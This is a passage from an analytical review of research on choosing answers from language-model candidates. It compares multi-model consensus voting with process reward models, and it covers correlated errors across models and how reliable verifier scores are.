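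Using a panel only to select answers wastes more of its ability when the panel is stronger. Liu replaced the voters with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together with Qwen3-235B, they solved 90% of the 2024 AIME when answering directly. As selectors on Qwen's pool, they scored 56.7%, which matched the oracle and was the highest score possible from that pool.

The result is different for DeepSeek's pool of candidates, where the gain is 13.3 points on the 2024 AIME, 10.0 on the 2025 AIME and 3.5 on OlympiadBench. A pool from a good generator can be worth having because it contains more correct answers, and the vote only has to pick one of them.

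Three strong solvers helped Qwen3-235B more than most of the verifiers did, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from their agreement rather than their ability. That distinction affects how to interpret the head-to-head result, though it doesn't matter to a user who only wants the most accurate system.

### Would a better single model do as well?

Self-consistency with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved two more problems than consensus on Qwen's pool on the 2024 AIME and four more on the 2025 AIME, where it also beat the full panel answering directly. By the operation counts used earlier, twelve solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2 take about 888 billion × T operations, around 20% more than Qwen's pool plus the panel. A user could therefore have gained more on these exams by changing the generator than by changing the selector, with similar compute.

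The other benchmarks don't support a general rule. Sampling DeepSeek-V3.2 many times was about as accurate as consensus across several models on OlympiadBench and GSM8K, but 2.2 points less accurate on MATH-500. On the science and general-knowledge questions, at least as the study graded them, it was further behind, by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.1 on GPQA.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 would be more important comparisons, because the panel's accuracy seems to have depended heavily on them. When the panel answered the 2024 AIME directly, removing either one cut its accuracy from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it. Liu's tables don't give the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi-K2.5 alone on the mathematics benchmarks, so a user can't tell whether the panel was any better than its best member. Liu replies that users rarely know in advance which member is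 best. That is true for a new subject, but a modest set of graded problems would usually identify a much stronger model.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares the majority vote of each possible panel of three models, 455 panels drawn from 15 models of varying strength, with the panel's best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on 200 MMLU-Pro questions and 2 points less accurate on a set of easier benchmarks, because the weaker members too often outvoted the strongest one.

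Combining different models helped when they were about equally good. Chen formed groups of three from six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared them with three samples from the best single model. The mixed groups were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and were ahead by 1.0 to 5.0 points in all 60 random divisions of the data. On MATH-500, however, the advantage was 2.0 points and not significant. This supports the idea behind consensus, though the benefit is far smaller than 20 points.

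Letting a single model reason for longer can help even more. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME with long written reasoning before its answer and 40.1% without it. Changing this setting improved accuracy far more than any selector could have with Liu's pool, whose oracle scored 56.7%. Long reasoning takes more compute per answer, but the comparison still suggests that a user should check the generator's settings before adding a selector.

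### Why some of the scores look too low

The Qwen report also shows which of the study's scores are plausible. Its figures are averages over single answers, so a vote over twelve samples should normally score somewhat higher with the same settings.

| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's report, long reasoning on | 85.7 | 81.5 | 98.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen's report, long reasoning off | 40.1 | 24.7 | 91.2 | 62.9 |
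| Liu, twelve-sample vote | 36.7 | 33.3 | 95.2 | 33.3 |

The mathematics scores in the study look like those of a model with long reasoning turned off. They are probably sound, but the models can do much better. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives its model 93.1% on the 2025 AIME with reasoning on, compared with 53.3% for the twelve-sample vote in Liu's test. At 93%, a selector could gain only about two more problems.

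The GPQA score is almost 30 points below Qwen's own figure with long reasoning turned off, so turning it off does not explain the low score. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28.8% in the study and 82.4% in its developer's report, though the developer's test had reasoning on.

The gap is similar on MMLU-Pro, where the four-model panel scored 45.8% and Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on 200 of the benchmark's questions. Different questions and settings could account for a few points of this 39-point gap, but hardly for all of it.

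One possible cause is that Liu's prompt asked for numbered steps that each ended with a named value, which suits a calculation better than a question about biology. Some replies may also have reached the length limit before giving a final answer.

Some of the GPQA answers quoted in the paper suggest that the models may also have answered without seeing the options. Chen asked models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Subtracting that 15-point average drop from Qwen's 62.9% leaves about 48%, so missing options would explain roughly half the gap.

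Faulty grading could explain the rest. Chen found that an early version of the program that extracted answers had produced accuracy figures that were off by 26 points for one model and by 5 points on average across the 15 models. The errors were largest for models that wrote long replies, and the prompt in Liu's study required long replies.

The stronger panel's result is further evidence of a grading problem. Kimi-K2-Thinking scores 84.5% on GPQA in the DeepSeek report, so a panel with that model and Claude Opus 4.8 should have found most of the correct candidates in Qwen's pool. The pool contained a correct candidate for 105 of the 198 questions, and this panel found one for 71, the same number as the weaker panel. The equal scores would be surprising if the panels' knowledge of science limited them, but not if the program often failed to match equivalent answers.

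Liu points out that the same program graded every selector. That prevents deliberate or systematic favoritism in the final marking, but grading errors can still affect the comparison. Consensus, unlike a PRM, also uses answer matching to count votes. If the pool contains a correct answer in two forms and the grader accepts only one, the PRM may pick the other and get no credit, while consensus picks whichever form matches the panel's answers. This could help either selector, so the GPQA and MMLU-Pro results are weak evidence about which one chooses better.

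Test scores can be noisy even when the grading is good. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models under slightly different conditions. Changing only the order of GPQA's options or the position of the correct one usually moved scores by more than 5 points, which exceeds consensus's lead over the 72B PRM. They also found that it generally took an average of about 32 runs to come within a point of their 64-run average. Results from a single pool of candidates for each of 30 AIME problems are much less reliable than a 32-run average.

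### What the robustness checks add

Liu repeated parts of the experiment with other models to address likely objections. In the most useful check, DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced the original generator and Qwen3-235B joined the voters. Consensus again beat self-consistency by 20 points on the 2024 AIME, matching the oracle. It also won by 4.8 points on OlympiadBench, 6.6 on GPQA and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, all significant differences. The two selectors tied on the 2025 AIME and were within a point of each other on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

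This check partly answers the objection about better single models, because a user who had already switched to DeepSeek-V3.2 could still gain from adding a panel, at least on some kinds of problem. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 were on the panel both times, so the gain could still have come mainly from their ability.

With the open-weight panel, consensus still beat self-consistency by 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 5.1 on OlympiadBench. The stronger panel did slightly better than the original on OlympiadBench, at 73.7%, and matched the oracle on both AIMEs. These checks show that the advantage over self-consistency doesn't depend on one particular panel.

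Pool size affects the lead over self-consistency more than Liu's summary suggests. Going from four candidates to twelve widened the lead from 6.6 to 20.0 points on the 2024 AIME and from 5.0 to 7.2 on OlympiadBench. On GPQA the lead shrank from 5.0 to 2.6 points because self-consistency improved from 28.3% to 33.3% with more votes. Self-consistency might catch up on GPQA with a larger pool.

The matched-accuracy test comes closest to separating the effect of agreement from that of model accuracy. Liu compared groups of two, three or four different models with equally large groups of samples from one model. The single-model results were averaged over all four models, so that voters in both kinds of group were equally accurate on average. If accuracy alone explained the result, both should do about equally well. On the 2024 AIME, the mixed groups did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points. On the 2025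 AIME and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Liu reports only the 2024 AIME result in the main text, as evidence that consensus works because models make different mistakes, and gives the others in the appendix.

Liu attributes the weaker results to models that were more equal in strength and made fewer different mistakes to exploit. If that is right, the benefit of mixing models is least certain when a user has several equally good ones, which is when consensus ought to be most attractive. Chen's gain of 2.7 points at similar accuracy is much closer to these smaller figures than to the 2024 AIME result.

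Liu compared consensus with trained verifiers (PRMs) on only one generator's candidates, and did not include them when varying the generator, panel or pool size. The evidence that consensus beats self-consistency is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats PRMs.

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with trained verifiers by early December 2026. Chen's work and the video study are relevant, but neither compares a panel's agreement with a PRM on the same candidates.

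### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test should separate problem-solving ability from the method of choosing, for example by using the same outside models in two conditions. In one, each model would solve the problem, and their agreement would decide which candidate is picked. In the other, each would grade the candidates, and their scores would decide. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the method. Liu had Qwen3-235B grade its own candidates from 0 to 10, which gave 30.0% on the 2024 AIME, but no panel member graded them. The test should also report how well each outside model does alone and how well they do together without the candidate pool.

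The two selectors should also have the same budget, which Liu's experiment did not ensure. With a fixed sum per question, the user could spend what the PRM saves on more candidates, or spend the panel's share on a better generator. The test should include the agreement cascade too, since it is a cheaper form of consensus.

The comparison should test each method as a competent user would set it up. The PRM should be recent and suited to the subject, and its scores should be tested both alone and in a weighted vote. The consensus panel should be chosen using a separate set of graded problems. The models should run with their normal reasoning settings, on problems hard and new enough to leave room for improvement.

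The test also needs more problems. Suppose two selectors really differ by δ in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the problems. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of problems needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

Confirming a 3-point difference between selectors would take about 860 problems if exactly one selector is right on 10% of them. Confirming a one-point lead, like the one over AceMath on MATH-500, would take about 3,100 if exactly one is right on 4%. Researchers should check the grading of problems on which the selectors differ, since only those affect the result, and repeat the test with several independently sampled pools of candidates.

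## How often do different models agree on the same wrong answer?

When most models get a problem wrong, a vote among them can pick the right answer only if their wrong answers differ. Suppose two of five models solve a problem and three get it wrong. The right answer wins with two votes if the other three models answer 12, 18 and 20, but loses three votes to two if they all answer 12.

The all-wrong rate is the share of problems that every model in a panel gets wrong, whether or not their answers match. A panel that answers directly can't get these problems right under any voting rule. The shared-error rate is the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Shared errors are more dangerous because users can take disagreement as a warning, but a shared error looks the same as a unanimous correct answer.

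The rate at which all models give the same wrong answer cannot exceed the rate at which all of them are wrong, which cannot exceed the most accurate model's error rate. A vote can also fail when most models share a wrong answer and a minority is right, so its error rate is usually higher than the first two rates.

### Liu's formula

Liu predicts the shared-error rate from four numbers:

- **a**, the average accuracy of the panel members
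- **ρ**, the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same problems
- **s**, the chance that an erring model gives the problem's common wrong answer
- **M**, the number of models

The formula assumes that every member has the same chance p of solving a given problem, and that p varies from problem to problem following a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with mean a. The higher ρ is, the more the problems divide into ones that nearly every model solves and ones that nearly every model misses. Averaging (1 − p)^M over all problems gives

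all-wrong rate = Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Each erring model then gives the common wrong answer with probability s, so

shared-error rate = s^M × all-wrong rate.

If a = 0.5, ρ = 0.5, s = 0.5 and M = 4, then k is 1, and the four factors are 0.5/1, 1.5/2, 2.5/3 and 3.5/4, which multiply to 0.273. All four models are wrong on 27.3% of problems. Since 0.5⁴ is 0.0625, they share a wrong answer on 0.273 × 0.0625 = 1.7% of problems. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on 6.25% of problems and share a wrong answer on 0.4%.

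Doubling the panel to eight models lowers the predicted all-wrong rate only to 20%, but it almost eliminates predicted shared errors, lowering their rate to 0.08%.

That conclusion depends on s being the same for every problem. Suppose instead that half the problems have a single wrong answer that every erring model gives (s = 1), and the other half have no shared wrong answer (s = 0). The average s is still 0.5, but four models share an error on half of the 27.3%, or 13.7% of problems, eight times the formula's figure. Eight models would still share an error on about 10% of problems. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often models share an error wherever a few questions have a wrong answer that strongly attracts erring models.

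### How well it fits

Across seven benchmarks, the formula's predictions of the vote's accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. They were within 1.2 points on four benchmarks, but 5.6 points too high on the 2024 AIME and 9.8 points too high on the 2025 AIME. We should expect a fairly close fit, because Liu measured the formula's inputs, including average accuracy, on the same panel and problems. For a stronger panel, with its own measured inputs, the average error was 3.6 points.

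The table shows the results for the four-model panel answering directly. The last column is the measured shared-error rate divided by the share of problems on which the panel was unanimous.

| Benchmark | Panel unanimous | Shared-error rate, measured | Shared-error rate, predicted | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
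| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 29.8% |

The table does not support Liu's conclusion that shared errors are near zero in mathematics and more common in science, because the rate is higher on OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, than on GPQA, a science benchmark. The two AIMEs show no shared errors, but they contain only 60 problems in total, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

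A low shared-error rate also doesn't guarantee that unanimous answers are reliable. On GPQA, the panel shared an error on only 3.0% of questions, but it was unanimous on only 26 questions and wrong on six of them. Liu's figures for how wrong answers cluster on GPQA imply that all four models were wrong on roughly 48% of the questions, mostly with different answers.

These predictions use a refined formula that allows several common wrong answers per problem. It replaces s^M with s₁^M + s₂^M + …, where s₁ is the share of erring models that give the most common wrong answer, s₂ the share that give the next, and so on. With a single s, the average error on accuracy doubles to 5.5 points, and the predicted shared-error rate on MMLU-Pro is 41.1%. Liu says the refinement corrects this overestimate by allowing for several tempting options, but extra terms can only raise the sum, so the prediction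 can fall only if s₁ is smaller than the original s. With Liu's s₁ for MMLU-Pro, 0.75, the simple formula gives about 15%, so the overestimate must come from how Liu estimated s in the simple version.

The 14.3% measured on MMLU-Pro is doubtful. A grading problem, which probably lowered all of Liu's MMLU-Pro scores, is a more likely cause than the ten-option format, which Liu says makes models choose the same wrong answer. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all match only once in 729 times, compared with once in 27 for three wrong options. Chen also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of this panel, was wrong on only 15% of 200 MMLU-Pro questions. A panel's shared-error rate cannot exceed any member's error rate, so 14.3% would mean that the other three models repeated nearly every mistake Sonnet made. The two samples of questions differ, but it seems more likely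 that the grader rejected many correct answers on which the panel agreed.

### What a shared error looks like

Liu inspected all six shared errors that the grader recorded on GPQA. Three of them, described earlier, depended on format or units. Excluding the two that were purely about format lowers the rate to 2.0%.

The clearest shared mistake concerns a synchrocyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles each time they cross a gap. All four models calculated that the particles needed 2,500 revolutions, while the reference answer was 3,536. Liu attributes the error to a shared modeling assumption. Arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers. The reference answer is √2 times the models' answer, which would fit if they all assumed that the particles crossed the gap at full voltage when the actual voltage was lower.

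The other two cases are less clear. In one, the models left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. In the other, they linked an absorption line to the 21-centimeter line of hydrogen, but the reference answer was the cold atomic gas between stars. That gas is mostly hydrogen and absorbs at 21 centimeters, so the models may have identified the line correctly and described it differently.

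### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

Larger studies find that models choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

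| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These rates apply only to questions that both models missed, whereas a shared-error rate covers all questions. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, their shared-error rate is 12%.

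Under Liu's simple formula, two erring models match with probability s², so a 60% match rate implies an s of about 0.77. Four erring models would then all give the same wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% in the worked example above.

More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often when they erred. On Helm, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. This is a problem for consensus, which needs strong models. The trend may arise partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors are on questions with a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key, where models would naturally agree on the "wrong" option.

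### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses correlation as a loss of votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With no correlation this equals k, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/φ and never passes it.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs. The reference label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not have raised that number above about 2.6. If the errors had been independent after allowing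 for the difficulty of each item, the models' vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On three other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

In this study, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, an all-wrong rate of 5.1%. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. That leaves about 29 items where they all gave the same wrong answer, a shared-error rate of 2.9%. On the other all-wrong items, about 22, the models split between the two wrong labels.

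Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd, since the sample deliberately included items on which people were divided. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different developers and 0.68 between samples from one model. By the same formula, four models from different developers have about 1.7 effective votes, compared with four if their errors were independent. One model has fewer than 1.5, however many times it is sampled.

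Effective votes may understate how useful voting is on open-ended problems. The formula counts only whether models are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. A correct answer can still win with a few votes if the wrong answers differ, but wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only two or three possible labels.

### When every model fails

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all got the same problem wrong. This happened on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No vote among these models could therefore score above 94.8% on these problems, but the 5.2% figure doesn't measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

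The true rate is probably much lower. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on these problems, while Loo measured 98% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. In Liu's study, Qwen3-235B produced at least one correct candidate for all but seven of the benchmark's 500 problems, so it could solve at least ten of Chen's 17 "impossible" problems. Chen's program looked for a matching final answer, and a program that rejects an equivalent form of an answer will mark every model wrong on the same problem.

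Chen's mathematical point does not depend on these figures. The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate how often a panel of three or more fails together. The invented example below has two panels of three models, A, B and C, and lists which models get each problem wrong.

| Problem | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
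| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four problems, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so the panels have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations. But the all-wrong rate is 25% in the first panel and zero in the second. Majority voting still works better in the first panel, where the majority is right on three of the four problems, than in the second, where it is right only on problem 1.

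Liu's formula must assume that difficulty follows a beta distribution to derive the all-wrong rate from pairwise correlation. Chen tested another standard model, a Gaussian copula, which also needs an assumption beyond the pairwise correlations. Even when fitted to every pairwise correlation, it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.3%, while the observed rate was 5.2%. A simpler version was accurate for pairs but underestimated the rate by more as the pool grew, so the error should matter less for a panel of four than for one of 67. A user with graded problems can avoid the assumption by counting the problems that every model got wrong.

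That count also limits a panel's gain over its best member, which can be at most that member's error rate minus the all-wrong rate, or 16.4 − 5.2 = 11.2 points in Chen's MATH-500 test. Unweighted votes rarely get close to this limit. In the three-model panels described earlier, they usually trailed the best member, and mixing models helped only when the models were about equally accurate. In that matched test, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples from the best one.

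Giving models multiple-choice options can make it less likely that they are all wrong, but more likely that those that are wrong agree. When Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions as multiple choice, at least one model was right on every question. Without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them, or 12.7%. Even a guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right, so a large pool is unlikely to be all wrong. But there are only three wrong answers to choose from, so models that err are more likely to match.

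### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. All 15 were wrong on the same question only five times (1.6%), so they all chose the same wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions. Yet the majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and on 43 of those at least one model had the right answer. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's mistakes to correlated errors, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% figure is much higher than the rates Kim and colleagues found, though it may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.

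The models' unequal ability must also have affected the result. The 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, averaging about 75%. The vote was nearly ten percentage points more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the four best models. A vote among those four would have been a fairer test of consensus.

Even the five questions that every model failed are poor evidence that models share false beliefs. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and one depended on a document that the models did not receive. Manrique and colleagues classify the other two as ambiguous or as matters of contested legal doctrine.

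*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested polling on five benchmarks in other subjects where answers are hard to check. It found no consistent gain, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, covers polls of many models as well as repeated samples from one, and reports that the models often made the same mistakes.

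### Does it help to choose different developers?

A developer's name is a weak guide to which models fail together. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points, far smaller than the effect of accuracy. Also on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

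Kohli found that models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family removed two models from the panel and lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. The strongest models also tended to fail on the same items.

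Liu's measurements are just as mixed. The errors of three Qwen models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for models from different developers. But on GSM8K, GPQA and the 2025 AIME, the Qwen models' errors were less correlated than those of the models from different developers.

There is a stronger case for using different models instead of asking one model repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 samples per question from several OpenAI models. The largest, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. However, in the paper's exploratory check with three Claude models, the two smaller ones shared wrong answers with the OpenAI models more often than chance would predict.

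Lower correlation may also do little to reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. There is only one way to be wrong about a false claim, namely to accept it, so for these claims the all-wrong rate and the shared-error rate are the same. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

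shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. With two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared-error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both models' error rates to 15% reduces the shared-error rate to 6.8%.

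Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Their main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, instead of the models' written verdicts. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared-error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the shared-error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair would tell a user much more than checking that the two models come from different companies. Shared-error rates may differ for written answers to open-ended problems, which can be wrong in more than one way.

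A measure of how models write may be more useful than their developers' names for predicting shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compared how well a compression program shrank the two models' responses together and separately, because responses that share patterns compress better together. They then removed the part of the result due only to the responses' length and the characters in them, which left a measure of how differently the two models put text together.

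Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on each of the study's ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216, and about half as strong with better measures of meaning.

They then formed five-model panels and compared the 200 most diverse with panels of similar accuracy. A panel gave an answer only when at least three of its models agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the other panels. The diverse panels also had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 on which all five models were wrong. When all five were wrong, they agreed on one answer less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Choosing models this way needs no graded answers, but the gain is small and a user still has to find models that are accurate enough.

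### Detecting shared errors without labels

Contradictions can reveal shared errors that agreement alone cannot. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model judges the claims separately and labels both true, it is wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which. If two models both label both claims true, they have accepted the same false claim.

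The share of contradictory claim pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on the shared-error rate. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. A user without labels would see these six contradictions and know that the shared-error rate is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its verdicts are consistent and the user can't detect the shared error. The real rate is 10%.

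After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes", the bound captured between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all their remaining errors are consistent, so a result of zero is not evidence that a panel is safe.

The method extends easily to larger panels by counting the claim pairs on which every member accepts both claims. It is harder to use with a panel that solves problems, because someone would have to turn the answers into pairs of opposing claims. A badly written pair in which both claims are true would look like a shared error. The result would also measure how well the models judge claims, which may differ from how often they reach the same wrong answer when solving problems alone.

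## When are step scores unreliable, and does combining them with votes help?

A PRM's scores become less reliable when the subject or the generator differs from those in its training data, and when a solution contains an error that a later step corrects. Weighting votes by these scores often works better than returning the top-scoring candidate, and in most tests it beats a plain vote by a few points. The main tests all use samples from one model at a time.

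### Unfamiliar subjects

The three step-scoring verifiers in Liu's comparison had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 on MATH-500, but between 0.56 and 0.61 on GPQA, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC of AceMath, the outcome reward model, fell less, from 0.78 to 0.69.

Grading errors probably exaggerate the drop. If the grader marks some correct candidates wrong, the "wrong" group contains solutions that deserve high scores, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a quarter of the GPQA candidates marked wrong were actually correct. A PRM with a true AUROC of 0.83 would then appear to have 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. The 7B PRM fell from 0.83 to 0.61, so errors at that rate would explain about a third of its drop.

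A mathematics PRM can still be useful outside mathematics. Fadeeva and colleagues used the same 7B PRM with a small Qwen mathematics model as the generator. Both votes in the table use 25 samples, and the weighted vote adds up the PRM's scores for each answer.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6 | 38.7 | 43.6 | 38.5 |
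| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 44.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 44.2 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 38.0 |

Weighting the votes by the PRM's step scores gained 4.0 points on MATH, 3.6 on ScienceQA and 3.2 on CommonsenseQA, but almost nothing on the logic puzzles. The scores therefore helped in some subjects far from the PRM's training data.

Beam search relies on the scores much more heavily, because it extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those with the highest step scores. On the three benchmarks outside mathematics, it was less accurate than a single unguided sample. The harder a system selects for high scores, the more it can favor solutions that the PRM overrates. On one OlympiadBench problem about a sequence, beam search kept calculating more terms, because each calculation was correct and scored 1.000. By step 11 it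 had reached the 21st term and had not begun the argument the problem needed.

### Training a verifier on more subjects

A developer can try to avoid the problem by training on many subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier under the same conditions: an ordinary PRM, an ordinary outcome reward model and a generative version of each.

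The first experiments were in mathematics, with verifiers trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Among the verifiers that only produced a score, the PRM beat the outcome model, as in earlier work. The generative verifiers did better than both.

They then trained on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which include law and health. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each training question, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the steps. The ordinary PRM was no better than the outcome model, and the generative step verifier was the weakest of the four. The generative outcome verifier did best overall, had no marked weakness in any subject, and also led on GPQA. On medical and legal questions, both generative verifiers clearly beat the two that only produced scores, but this test covered only two of the five generators because the others did worse than guessing.

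Noisy labels could explain why the ordinary PRM lost its advantage outside mathematics. People labelled the mathematics steps, but a language model labelled the rest, so these results do not show that step scoring itself fails in other subjects. When Lee and colleagues reversed some of the labels in PRM800K to test the effect of bad labels, the ordinary PRM was highly sensitive to the change, while the generative verifiers were less affected.

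The generative step checker had a different problem, because a filter removed many long solutions from its training data. The filter kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first mistake, and a long solution offers more chances to disagree. This left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative outcome verifier, although the two had nearly equal amounts of data in mathematics. The step checker gained least over a majority vote in subjects where its training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions (a correlation of −0.625). Loosening the filter and having Gemini 2.0 Flash correct the labels both kept more of the data, but neither brought the lengths much closer or improved accuracy, so the length mismatch is a plausible but unproven explanation for the smaller gains.

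When the researchers trained each verifier on one subject at a time instead of many, the two score-only verifiers became much less accurate, while the generative ones lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. A generative verifier may therefore suit a subject with little training data, but it is much slower. The generative outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds per solution with ten checks each, over 100 times as long as a score-only verifier.

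### Unfamiliar generators

A PRM learns from solutions by particular models, and another model may lay out its work differently or make different mistakes. Rollout labels also depend on the completer, since a stronger model might reach the correct answer from a step where the completer usually failed.

Kuang and colleagues tested two PRMs that show this effect. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B, and their names suggest that one was trained on a Mistral model's solutions and the other on a DeepSeek model's. The table shows accuracy on MATH when each PRM chose the highest-scoring of 32 candidates.

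| Generator | "Mistral" PRM | "DeepSeek" PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.4 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 55.2 | 57.6 |
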